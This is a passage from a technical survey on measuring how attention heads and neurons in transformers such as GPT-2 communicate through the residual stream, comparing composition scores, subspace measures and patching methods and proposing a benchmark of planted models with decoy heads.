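The score is easier to interpret when each matrix is broken into single directions by singular value decomposition. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared gain that belongs to its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ the same share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. Then

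$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

The chance level follows from this formula, as Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows. (This is not the Wang of the IOI study.) Suppose someone rotates the writer's directions at random in a $d$-dimensional stream. A unit vector has $d$ squared coordinates that add up to 1, so the squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages $1/d$. $C^2$ is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so

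$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

for any pair of matrices. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, chance is a score of about 0.036. The toy stream has four dimensions and a chance level of 0.5, so 0.71 is less impressive than it sounds.

A bug in Elhage and colleagues' code affected their original diagram of these scores. A shortcut for multiplying the matrices made the code compute a different quantity, which responded strongly to induction heads and filtered out other composition. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

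### Why the raw score is noisy

The composition score works on small models but performs poorly on GPT-2. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it in *Talking Heads* on pairs of heads that the IOI study had already shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

The formula for $C^2$ suggests this is because a channel that carries one important fact may barely raise the score when the heads' other directions carry something else. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 directions. If all of them have equal gain and the reader and writer use exactly the same 64, the score is only 0.125. If they share a single direction and the other 63 are oriented at random, the score is about 0.039, close to the chance level of 0.036.

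Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, describe other problems with the Frobenius norm. It treats every input direction as equally likely, although real activations favour some directions, and a few directions with large gain can dominate the score. The score also changes noticeably under standard preprocessing that rewrites the weights without changing the model's output, but a measure of how two components communicate should be the same for equivalent weights.

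### Channels one direction wide

Merullo and colleagues addressed this problem by scoring each direction separately. They wrote a head's matrix as a sum of 64 simple matrices, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another, and calculated a composition score for each simple matrix.

The noise largely disappeared. For Q-composition, one component of S-Inhibition Head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with Name Mover 9.9, and the other S-Inhibition Heads showed a similar pattern. For V-composition, Duplicate Token Head 3.0 connected to the S-Inhibition Heads mainly through two of its components.

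To test the channels, the researchers set one component's gain to zero in the weights and ran the model on IOI sentences. They measured head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated name. Removing a head's highest-scoring component generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. These reductions are modest, but each edit changed only one of 64 components in one of four heads that do similar work.

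A second experiment gives stronger evidence of what the channel carries. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a vector along one component's output direction and varied its length. Moving from one end of the range to the other switched head 9.9 from avoiding the first name in the sentence to avoiding the second. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about the sentence, so the direction itself must encode "first" or "second". Components outside the channel did not have this effect. Manipulating the mechanism also improved GPT-2's recall of items from a list, often by more than 20%, which suggests that the model uses it for more than IOI.

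They did not find a similarly narrow channel for K-composition when they tested previous-token and induction heads. This may be due to the task rather than a flaw in the method. Choosing between two names needs one direction, but an induction head has to recognise which of roughly 50,000 tokens came before. In the toy example, the K-composition matrix used every available token direction.

Merullo and colleagues also relied on the IOI study to know which heads to examine. They report that they could find almost the whole IOI circuit from the weights, but only after identifying a component through which two of the circuit's heads communicate.

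### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa and colleagues ignore gain altogether. Their Projection Kernel compares the 64-dimensional subspace a writer can write to with the one a reader can read from:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those, and so on. If the subspaces share exactly ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, PK is 10. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, PK averages $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

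On a two-layer model, PK picked out both links from previous-token heads to the main induction head, while the composition score picked out only one. On GPT-2 small, the highest PK values included those for Q-composition from S-Inhibition Head 8.10 to Name Mover 9.6 and K-composition from Previous Token Head 4.11 to induction heads.

For a numerical comparison, they labelled 36 of GPT-2's 144 heads, mostly from the IOI study, and ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when labelled heads appear near the top of the ranking.

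| Measure | Q-composition | K-composition | V-composition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

A random ranking would score roughly 0.25, the share of heads with a label, so the composition score does little better than chance. PK is clearly better for queries and keys, but for values it is worse than Procrustes similarity, an older way to compare two matrices.

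This comparison rewards a measure for ranking labelled heads highly, whether or not the two heads in a pair communicate, so it tests less than it appears to. Some links in the IOI circuit are also missing from even the top 30 for each type of composition. Ignoring gain is another drawback, because a direction that the reading head barely amplifies counts as much as one it amplifies strongly.

### A map of every pair

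Wang returned to the composition score and applied it to every possible writer and reader, including neurons, the embedding and the final layer that produces the logits. In GPT-2 small that is 633 million connections. To compare them, Wang converts each into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between $C^2$ and its chance level:

$$z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[C^2]}}$$

The variance has an exact formula that depends only on how each matrix's gain varies across directions. Only about 4% of head pairs in a randomly initialised GPT-2 fall more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with most pairs after training.

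| Type, GPT-2 small | Above chance ($z \ge 2$) | Below chance ($z \le -2$) |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | 55% | 34% |
| Q-composition | 61% | 27% |
| V-composition | 25% | 65% |

Wang calls head pairs that score below chance "avoidant", because their subspaces are closer to perpendicular than random ones would be. In Pythia-160M, the strong pairs appeared within the first thousand training steps and most of the avoidance developed later, so training seems to separate some heads as well as connect others.

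About half of all head pairs have a z-score above 2, so that threshold is a poor criterion for an edge. Wang therefore compares each pair with others of the same composition type and layer distance and keeps the outliers, which leaves 1,051 of GPT-2's 28,512 possible head-to-head connections. By this measure, Previous Token Head 4.11 is the strongest K-composition writer into every induction head, though nothing in the method refers to induction.

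The map may still miss channels like those Merullo and colleagues describe. In the earlier example with equal gains, a pair that shares one direction and is otherwise random has a z-score of about 8. That pair would not stand out, because the median z-score among K-composition pairs above chance is 16.

### Ablating a community

A clustering algorithm divided the connected heads of GPT-2 small into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained the five heads that behave most like induction heads. Wang tested this community on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The induction gain is the average loss on the first copy minus the average loss on the second, so it measures how much the model benefits from copying. The table shows the share of this gain that disappears under mean ablation. Values above 100% mean the model did worse on the repeat than on the first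 copy.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads ablated | Whole community ablated | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
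| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The results for GPT-2 small and medium are strong. The GPT-Neo result is not evidence, as Wang concedes, because ablating random heads does nearly as much damage as ablating the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of the model's heads, and half of the heads in the layer-matched control come from the community. The claim that the result replicates across six models therefore overstates the evidence.

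Even in GPT-2 small, the ablation tests which heads belong together but not the edges between them, because it removes whole heads, including their outputs to components outside the community. A map with the right groups but the wrong edges inside them would pass.

In a more direct test of the scores, Wang ranked GPT-2's neurons by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads and ablated the top 1,000. This removed 19.5% of the induction gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers.

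Wang also used the scores to choose two directions of the residual stream, favouring those that the heads use heavily and that carry position more than word identity. Deleting both at every layer removed 82–96% of the induction gain in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. But deleting the chosen directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats (natural-log units). A rise of 9.7 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 16,000, and a model damaged that badly can't be expected to copy either. The two directions look fairly specific to induction in GPT-2 small, where the loss rose by 1.6 nats, and much less so in the Pythia models, where it rose by at least 8.

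### Channels that carry nothing

Wang describes the map as showing potential connectivity, not the signals components actually send. A high score means that the weights would pass a signal along if the writing component produced one in the right direction, but that component might never do so on real text. Another component might also erase the signal before it is read. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading information from the stream and writing its negative back.

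Correlated activity is some evidence that a channel is in use. Wang found 2,066 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small in which one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. None would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But two neurons' activations can also be correlated because both neurons respond to the same word.

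Head 4.11 has the highest K-composition score with every induction head, yet ablating it alone removed only 1.9% of the induction gain. Either the model hardly uses this channel, or it does and other heads compensate for the ablation through self-repair. The K-composition score can't distinguish these cases.

Other channels are interference weights, which arise because feature directions overlap. Suppose a two-dimensional stream holds three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. One component writes 1 unit of the first feature, and another reads along the direction of the second. The second component receives $\cos 120° = -0.5$ units from a feature unrelated to the one it reads. Because a language model's features have to share dimensions, nearly every pair has some virtual weight between them, whether or not it serves a purpose.

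Anthropic's 2026 study of a one-layer model gives the example of a virtual weight from "IN" to "utions", two fragments that do not form a word. The study separates a weight's effectiveness from its helpfulness. This matters because interference can change a model's predictions for the worse, and an ablation that measures only the size of a weight's effect would count a weight that does this as part of the mechanism.

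Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised that model's loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. So most of the connections in the weights are dispensable, at least on average. A few of the removed weights might still matter for rare words, which hardly affect the average loss. A one-layer model also can't show how interference builds up as signals pass through the layers of a deeper model.

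### Measuring what a reader receives

Path patching tests whether a particular edge matters on particular prompts. To find out whether the S-Inhibition Heads act through the Name Movers' queries, an experimenter would:

1. run the original and the counterfactual prompt and save every head's output;
2. rerun the original with the S-Inhibition Heads' counterfactual outputs, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and save the queries that the Name Movers compute;
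3. run the original once more with only those queries replaced, and compare the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed stops the signal from reaching the Name Movers through a third head, but the IOI paper lets the MLPs recompute, so routes through MLPs still count as part of the direct connection. Path patching gives the most direct evidence that one component uses another's output, but each result concerns one chosen edge and, as with any resampling ablation, depends on the counterfactual.

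Other methods take apart the signals in a normal run. Attribution graphs do this for the information heads move, but they hold attention weights fixed and so can't explain why a head attends where it does. Anthropic's QK attributions (2025) address that gap. An attention score multiplies a query-side vector by a key-side vector, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

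$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b$$

Here $f_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$ and $d_a$ is its direction. With invented numbers for a Name Mover at the end of the apple sentence, the terms might be:

| Query feature | Key feature | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a name comes next | is a name | 3 | 3 |
| avoid the second name | is the second name | 0 | −2 |
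| Total | | 3 | 1 |

If these are the only two candidates, softmax gives "Mary" 88% of the attention. The first pair of features contributes most to both scores but doesn't affect how attention is split between the candidates, because softmax depends only on the difference between their scores. Ranking the terms by size would still put that pair first, even though it is the less informative one.

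A linear-graph method from May 2026 also works from activations and recovers the connections of the IOI circuit without intervening on the model. "Interpretability in the Wild" found those connections by patching, so the agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two patching methods would be. But a component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. When an experimenter ablates GPT-2's Name Movers, backup heads make up for most of the loss, and a method that never intervenes cannot detect this.

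Gradient-based methods work poorly for induction. Elhage and colleagues point out that, because attention saturates, these methods can assign almost no credit to the previous-token signal that determined where an induction head attends.

### What pairs of components leave out

All of these measures treat the stream as a sum that each component reads through a fixed linear map. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) makes that only approximately true. Before a component reads the stream, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and applies a learned scale and shift. Apart from the division, these steps apply the same operation to every input, so researchers can fold them into the weights. Wang does this, while Yamagiwa and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their main analysis.

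The division by $\sigma(x)$ remains, and $\sigma(x)$ depends on every writer. Suppose a writer's signal would contribute 2 to a reader before normalisation. If $\sigma(x)$ is 4, the reader receives 0.5. If an unrelated component then adds a large vector that raises $\sigma(x)$ to 8, the reader receives 0.25, although neither the writer nor the weights have changed. The ranking of writers into one reader at one position is unaffected, because all of their signals are divided by the same $\sigma(x)$. Chains of connections are hard to compare, however, because each step has its own $\sigma(x)$, which varies from prompt to prompt.

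A score for one writer and one reader also can't represent an effect that needs two writers. Suppose writers $a$ and $b$ each send 0 or 1 to a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. The neuron is active only when both send 1 (a logical "and"). If the constant were 0 instead of −1, it would be active when at least one of them sends 1 (a logical "or"). Composition scores ignore the constant, so the two versions of the neuron have identical scores with each writer.

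A version of this problem arises in attention, in the fourth term of the expanded attention score, where the writer contributes to both the queries and the keys. Wang proves that this term's normalised strength can't exceed either the K-composition or the Q-composition score, so a map of those two scores will not miss it entirely. The proof covers only the case where the same writer appears on both sides. When one head supplies the query and another supplies the key, each has its own score, but neither score shows that the two signals have to match.

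Wang's ablations include a real example of a joint effect. Ablating head 4.11 alone removed 1.9% of GPT-2's induction gain. Ablating the 24 members of its community other than the induction heads removed 13.5%, which was within the range for random sets. Ablating 4.11 and those 24 together removed 72.9%. Testing one head at a time would not have predicted this, and testing combinations soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, but 432,432 ways to choose two earlier heads and one later head that might read from both.

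## What tests of residual-stream composition would contain and add

No published benchmark appears to test whether a method correctly describes how one component uses another's output. The closest work is Wang's communication map, but there are no known correct answers to compare it with, so Wang could check it only by ablation and against circuits that other researchers had found. Yamagiwa and colleagues scored rankings of head pairs, but their labels show which heads matter, not which heads communicate. The planted model and the tests below are therefore proposals, and nobody has yet run them.

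Makelov and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that, to understand a circuit in terms of subspaces, researchers need an account of how one head's output combines with a later head's queries, keys and values.

### What the existing benchmarks leave out

| Benchmark | What it scores | Source of truth | Wiring | Q/K/V mode | Subspace | Unused channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIB, circuit track | output of circuits of different sizes | the full model's output | indirectly | no | no | no |
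| MIB, known IOI circuit | ranking of edges | trained-in circuit | yes | no | no | no |
| MIB, variable track | effect of swapping part of a vector | proposed algorithm | no | no | by effect only | no |
| InterpBench | ranking of edges | programs | yes | no | no | no |
| RAVEL | separate control of attributes | facts about entities | no | no | by effect only | no |
| CausalGym | change in odds after a swap | grammar | no | no | by effect only | no |
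| SAEBench | eight properties of a dictionary | mostly labelled text | no | no | by effect only | no |
| SynthSAEBench | match with planted features | planted directions | no | no | yes, but outside any model | no |
| FIND | descriptions of functions | the functions' code | no | no | no | no |
| AgenticInterpBench | descriptions of components | programs | no | no | no | no |

Only MIB and InterpBench score the connections between model components, and neither tests them closely. In their shared IOI model, each part of the circuit occupies a whole layer, so there is no correct answer for which head in one layer feeds which head in the next. On natural IOI prompts, MIB's choice of counterfactual inputs also means that a method can miss the connection from the Previous Token Heads to the Induction Heads' keys without lowering its score.

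MIB's files may already separate query, key and value inputs, since the usual graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges only if these inputs are counted separately. Arad and colleagues define an edge only as information flow between a pair of nodes, which does not settle the question. Separate entries would still not be enough to test the mode of composition, because the faithfulness score depends only on the output. Gupta and colleagues also left the choice of input open in both the training and the scoring of InterpBench.

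Existing methods already separate an attention head's query, key and value inputs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) draws an edge for each of the three from each component to each later head, with separate nodes for every token position, which gives GPT-2 small about 590,000 edges on an average IOI prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the ACDC paper, also splits heads three ways. But its 262-edge reference circuit for Greater-Than includes all three kinds of connection between attention heads, so it can't be used to check whether a method has chosen the right one. That check still needs a model in which the right connection is known.

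### Composition of tasks

"Composition" has a different meaning in some benchmarks. Generalized Associative Recall, from *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024), tests whether a language model can combine relations to reach an answer. For example, given that Ann owns the dog and the dog is in the kitchen, the model might have to say which room Ann's pet is in.

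A model could get a task right from memory, without any head using another head's output. Induction heads, by contrast, depend on composition between components, even though their task is only to repeat earlier text. So the accuracy of a model's answers can't show whether a description of how its components connect is correct.

The same paper also intervenes on attention heads. Its "strong" intervention sets a head's attention weight on the expected token to 1. The "weak" one copies attention weights from whichever other head in the model best fits the expected pattern, so it adds no information from outside the model. Both interventions show what a head does once it attends to the right token, but not which earlier component made it attend there.

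### A model with a planted connection

The proposed model is a two-layer transformer with no MLPs or LayerNorm. Each prompt pairs letters with digits and then repeats a letter, and the model has to produce the digit that followed that letter the first time. For example, the answer to "A 3 B 7 A" is "3". Every letter has a two-number code: A is (1, 1), B is (1, −1), C is (−1, 1) and D is (−1, −1).

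The residual stream has 16 dimensions. Two hold the current letter, two the previous letter, four the current digit and four the answer. No component reads the last four. The important heads are:

- **Writer 1**, which attends to the previous token and copies its letter code into the previous-letter dimensions.
- **Writer 2**, which does exactly the same and so provides a redundant path.
- **Reader**, whose queries read the current letter and whose keys read the previous letter. It copies the digit it attends to into the answer dimensions.
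- **Decoy**, which has the same query and key weights as Reader but copies the digit into the dimensions that nothing reads.

The writers are in the first layer, and Reader and Decoy are in the second. Each layer also has two idle heads, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible writer-reader pairs, two of which are real connections.

On "A 3 B 7 A", each writer adds (1, 1) to the stream at "3" and (1, −1) at "7", so the previous-letter dimensions hold (2, 2) at "3" and (2, −2) at "7". Reader's query at the last "A" is (1, 1), and its weights double the dot product. The attention score is 2 × (2 + 2) = 8 for "3" and 0 for the other four positions, so softmax gives "3" 99.9% of the attention. The model multiplies the attention on each digit by 10 to get its logit, so the logit for "3" is 9.98 higher than the logit for "7".

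An experimenter can replace the writers' signals in Reader's keys with their averages, which are zero because the four letter codes cancel out, or with signals from the counterfactual prompt "B 3 A 7 A". The table gives the logit of "3" minus the logit of "7".

| Signals replaced | With averages | With counterfactual signals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither writer's | 9.98 | 9.98 |
| One writer's | 9.15 | 0 |
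| Both writers' | 0 | −9.98 |

When an average replaces one writer's signal, the other writer's signal is almost enough by itself. An ACDC-style search with a tolerance of 1 would therefore discard whichever of the two edges it tested first and keep the other, finding half of the wiring. When a counterfactual signal replaces one writer's signal, the two signals conflict and leave the model with a tie.

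Decoy is a problem for a different set of methods. *EVERY COMPONENT IS A LOOKUP* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) measures a component's effect on a later head by how much the component's contribution to the attention score varies across positions. The next table compares this interaction score with other measures of the connection from Writer 1.

| Measure | Writer 1 to Reader | Writer 1 to Decoy |
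|---|---|---|
| K-composition score (chance level 0.25) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Interaction score | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Fall in logit difference, signal averaged | 0.84 | 0 |
| Fall in logit difference, counterfactual signal | 9.98 | 0 |
| EAP's estimate of that last fall | 0.09 | 0 |

Decoy receives the signal and attends to "3" as strongly as Reader does. The two heads have identical query and key weights, so no measure of how a writer affects their attention can distinguish them. A method has to follow their output instead. Chen and colleagues' method has a second stage that traces credit backwards from the answer, and this stage would assign Decoy no credit.

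The EAP result shows why the model needs softmax. Reader's attention is saturated, so EAP underestimates the effect by a factor of about 100. It still ranks the correct edge first here because every wrong edge scores exactly zero, which would not happen in a trained network.

Half of the decoys should instead read a direction that a writer could write to but never does on the task's prompts.

### The six tests

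Entrants would receive many planted models with different wiring. The chance levels below are for the model just described.

| Test | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Find the edges | share of the top two pairs that are real | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| Name the mode | accuracy averaged over query, key and value edges | 1/3 |
| Recover the subspace | overlap $S$, defined below | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| Reject the decoy | how often a real edge outranks its decoy, with ties counting half | 0.5 |
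| Predict two interventions | improvement on adding the separate effects | 0 for simple addition |
| Survive a change of basis | share of real edges found in both versions | (2/16)² = 0.016 |

The edge test uses precision instead of AUROC because AUROC is too lenient when real edges are rare. An entrant may name only as many edges as there are real ones, so it cannot name every pair.

For the mode test, the benchmark must contain equal numbers of query, key and value connections. If every planted model used key connections, a method that always output "key" would get a perfect score.

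**The subspace.** Suppose the planted signal occupies $r$ dimensions and an entrant proposes $k$ dimensions. The score is

$$S = \frac{1}{\max(k, r)} \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. In the planted model, $r = 2$. If an entrant gets one direction right and the other is 45 degrees off, the score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Dividing by the larger dimension stops anyone from winning with a very large subspace. Proposing all 16 dimensions gives 2/16, which is what a random pair of directions scores on average.

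In this small model, an entrant could pass by reporting everything Writer 1 writes. Larger versions should therefore have each writer also send unrelated signals to other components, so that the planted channel is only a small part of the writer's output, like the channels Merullo and colleagues tested.

**Two interventions at once.** Entrants submit a rule for combining edges, and the organisers use it to predict what happens when they replace two signals together on new prompts. The score is

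$$1 - \frac{\sum (\text{predicted} - \text{actual})^2}{\sum (\text{added} - \text{actual})^2}$$

where "added" is the prediction from summing the two separate effects. With averages, each replacement lowers the logit difference by 0.84, so addition predicts 8.31 for both together, but the real answer is 0. With counterfactual signals, addition predicts −9.98 and is exactly right. The benchmark needs both kinds of replacement, since the second would never reveal that the writers are redundant. An entrant could simply measure every pair of edges in advance. That would be a legitimate method, though a slow one in a model the size of GPT-2.

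**A change of basis.** The coordinates of the residual stream are partly arbitrary. If $M$ is any invertible matrix, multiplying every write matrix $W$ by $M$ and every read matrix $R$ by its inverse leaves each connection as it was:

$$(RM^{-1})(MW) = RW$$

Suppose someone stretches one of the two previous-letter dimensions in the planted model by a factor of 10 and shrinks the matching read weights by the same factor. The model's output on every prompt stays the same, but the K-composition score between Writer 1 and Reader falls from 0.71 to 0.14, which is below chance.

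Trained models allow fewer ways to change the residual stream without affecting behaviour, because LayerNorm does not commute with stretching. After LayerNorm's learned transformation is folded into the next weights, any rotation of the stream that keeps the all-ones vector fixed preserves the model's behaviour. These rotations also leave composition scores unchanged, but folding changes the scores, so the test should also compare the folded and unfolded weights.

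Organisers should also shuffle the heads within each layer, because otherwise a method that breaks ties by list order could look stable by accident. They need to rotate subspace answers back before comparing them, and they should use only rotations in the angle test, since stretching changes angles. Methods that patch whole components pass this test automatically. It is meant for measures of the weights and for methods that select individual coordinates.

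### From written weights to trained ones

Writing the weights by hand makes the answers certain, but it also makes the model unlike anything produced by training. The benchmark should therefore include trained versions. Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues used for InterpBench, would not be enough, because it swaps a component's whole output. Three further swaps between a base and a source prompt would pin down the connection:

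1. Swap the planted part of the writer's signal, in the reader's keys only. The answer should change as the program predicts.
2. Swap the same signal in the reader's queries and values. The answer should stay the same.
3. Swap everything else that the writer sends to the reader's keys. The answer should again stay the same.

After each training step, the organisers would copy the reader's query and key weights into the decoy and penalise any effect of the decoy's output on the answer. They would also need to train each model on several tasks, because single-task models have too few features to show superposition. Gupta and colleagues left feature-finding methods out of their evaluation for this reason, and the lack of superposition would also make the subspace test too easy.

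Organisers could also take the answers from the weights of a model that learned its own solution, rather than planting one, though only for a very simple architecture. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a trained two-layer, attention-only transformer and finds that its activations use four subspaces of the residual stream. These correspond to the embeddings, the first layer's output from the embeddings, the second layer's output from the embeddings, and the second layer's output from the first layer's output. Each subspace has one dimension per token and one per position, so a model with 10 tokens and 20 positions uses four subspaces of 30 dimensions. In these coordinates, the weight products can be read directly as attention scores between particular tokens and positions.

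### A second tier on language models

GPT-2 small has no ground truth to test against, but researchers have proposed a mode of composition for four connections between classes of heads in its IOI circuit. Chen and colleagues used 100 prompts to check whether their method recovers these connections. For each receiving class, they ranked the earlier heads that feed it through the proposed input.

| Connection | Mode | Head pairs | How often Chen and colleagues found it | Median rank |
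|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token to Induction | keys | 8 | 98% | 3 |
| Duplicate Token to S-Inhibition | values | 12 | 95% | 1 |
| Induction to S-Inhibition | values | 16 | 96% | 2 |
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | queries | 12 | 100% | 1 |

The method is fairly specific about mode. It found the S-Inhibition Heads in the Name Movers' key inputs only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. However, the ranking excludes heads in the first layer, which contains two of the three Duplicate Token Heads. Chen and colleagues observe that first-layer components receive a lot of credit whether or not the prompt poses the task. When they replaced the IOI prompts with matched controls, the circuit's named components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the rate for first-layer components hardly changed.

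These four connections give 48 head pairs out of 28,512 possible head-to-head connections, counting the three modes separately. They are only a partial reference. The claims are about classes of heads, so some of the 48 pairs may have no effect. The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness was also measured by ablating heads, as Miller and colleagues point out, so it does not show that the edges are correct.

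The list also omits real connections. Merullo and colleagues used the weights to look for other heads that communicate with the queries of Name Mover 9.9 and found four (6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3) that the circuit study had not identified. Head 8.3 gives about 35% of its attention to likely nouns and 5% to unlikely ones, so it may well help choose between candidates. A benchmark that counted such heads as errors would lower a method's score for finding them.

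The second tier should therefore measure only how many of the 48 pairs a method places in its top 1% of connections. A random ranking would place 1% of them there. Mode accuracy should again be averaged over the three modes, because 28 of the 48 pairs use values and a method that always output "values" would otherwise score 58%.

The other tests carry over in part:

- **Subspace.** Merullo and colleagues describe a three-dimensional inhibition subspace in GPT-2, which could act as a reference. It is not a fixed map of positions, though. As they lengthened a list of objects, each new object got its own slice of the space until the middle ones were squeezed together.
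- **Decoys.** An organiser could add a copy of head 9.9 with its output weights set to zero. GPT-2 would behave exactly as before, but every measure of Q-composition would give the copy the same score as the original. Entrants could spot the zeros, so this checks ordinary methods and not determined cheats.
- **Two interventions.** Wang's ablation of head 4.11 together with 24 other heads already supplies an example. Adding the separate effects predicts a loss of 15.4% of the induction gain, against an actual loss of 72.9%.
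- **Change of basis.** This test works in full, because rotating GPT-2's weights requires no knowledge of its circuits.

### Which baselines to run

A random ranking and a fixed answer for the mode are needed to confirm the chance levels. Beyond those, the baselines should cover the different kinds of evidence:

- **Weights alone:** the composition score, Merullo and colleagues' version for single directions, Yamagiwa and colleagues' Projection Kernel, and Wang's z-scores. These are cheap. Wang's full map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.
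- **Activations without intervention:** both of Chen and colleagues' measures. Across the Pythia models they tested, their interaction scores had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within a layer with the damage from cutting off a component's communication. Their backward tracing divides credit equally between queries, keys and values by design, so entrants would have to infer the mode from how a component ranks within each branch.
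- **Gradients:** EAP and EAP-IG with separate query, key and value edges.
- **Interventions:** path patching of every edge, with both averages and counterfactual signals.
- **Subspace methods:** distributed alignment search (DAS), with the main directions of variation in the writer's output as a simple comparison.

Running the same methods on copies with random weights would show how often they report connections that training never made.

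Path patching with counterfactual signals should find the edges, identify the mode of composition and reject the decoy in the small planted models. Its performance on those three tests is best treated as an upper bound for methods that use less compute. It has no built-in way to isolate a subspace or predict the effect of an untested combination, so the upper bound on those two tests is unknown.

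### Three objections

Planted models may be unrealistic. A method could fail on them because of how they were built, as plain EAP may have failed on InterpBench because of unusually small gradients. It could also succeed because the channels are so clean. Training several tasks into each model would help, but it would not reproduce the way GPT-2's connections developed. Planted models can still support a narrow negative conclusion. If a measure gives Decoy the same score as Reader when every weight is known, nobody should use that measure alone to claim that a connection in GPT-2 affects the output. A pass supports a much weaker conclusion, which is why there is a second tier.

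Another problem is that several wirings may be equivalent. This is manageable in the planted models because the redundancy is deliberate. Both writers belong in the answer, and the combination rule should record that either one is almost enough. Equivalent wirings are harder to handle in trained models. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the edges that ACDC kept with their EAP-IG ranks, dividing each rank by the size of ACDC's circuit. A value above 1 means that EAP-IG would have left the edge out of a circuit of the same size. Edges that ACDC found for every frequency band of words had median values of 0.39 to 0.50, depending on the model. In Pythia-410M, edges found for only one band had a median of 2.29, and 78% of them had values above 1.

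The two methods thus agree on much of the core but disagree about the periphery. This suggests limiting the second tier's edge references to connections that recur across prompt samples and methods, and leaving the rest unmarked. Doing so would bias the references towards connections that existing methods find easily. The test of two interventions is less prone to this bias, because its answers come from the model's behaviour and equivalent wirings should predict the same result.

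Finally, researchers may tune their methods to the benchmark. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* illustrates this risk by training a graph neural network on extra models in the style of InterpBench and then applying it to the 16 original cases. The best of 14 configurations reached a median edge AUROC of 0.902, close to the published 0.910 for EAP-IG. The test cases were held out, so this is a fair result on InterpBench, but it doesn't show whether the network learned how circuits work or only what InterpBench circuits tend to look like.

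To separate these possibilities, organisers would have to hold out whole families of models rather than individual ones. For example, they could train entrants' methods only on key connections with two-dimensional signals and test them on query connections with five-dimensional ones. It would also help to publish the code that generates practice models but keep the test models private. The IOI connections are already public, so the second tier would eventually need unpublished circuits as well.

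### When the tests would be unnecessary

The tests would add nothing if MIB and InterpBench already gave the same information. Running the baselines and their main variants on all three benchmarks and comparing the rankings would show whether they do. There would be no reason to maintain another benchmark if a good CMD (MIB's measure of a circuit's distance from the full model) and a good edge AUROC predicted good results on the six tests about as well as results on one half of the planted models predict results on the other half. It would also have to be true that no method did well on the existing benchmarks but failed on mode, decoys or combined interventions.

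Ten methods would be too few to establish this. A correlation of 0.9 across ten methods has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.98, so several important disagreements would still be possible. The comparison should therefore include many settings of each method and report the individual failures alongside the correlation.

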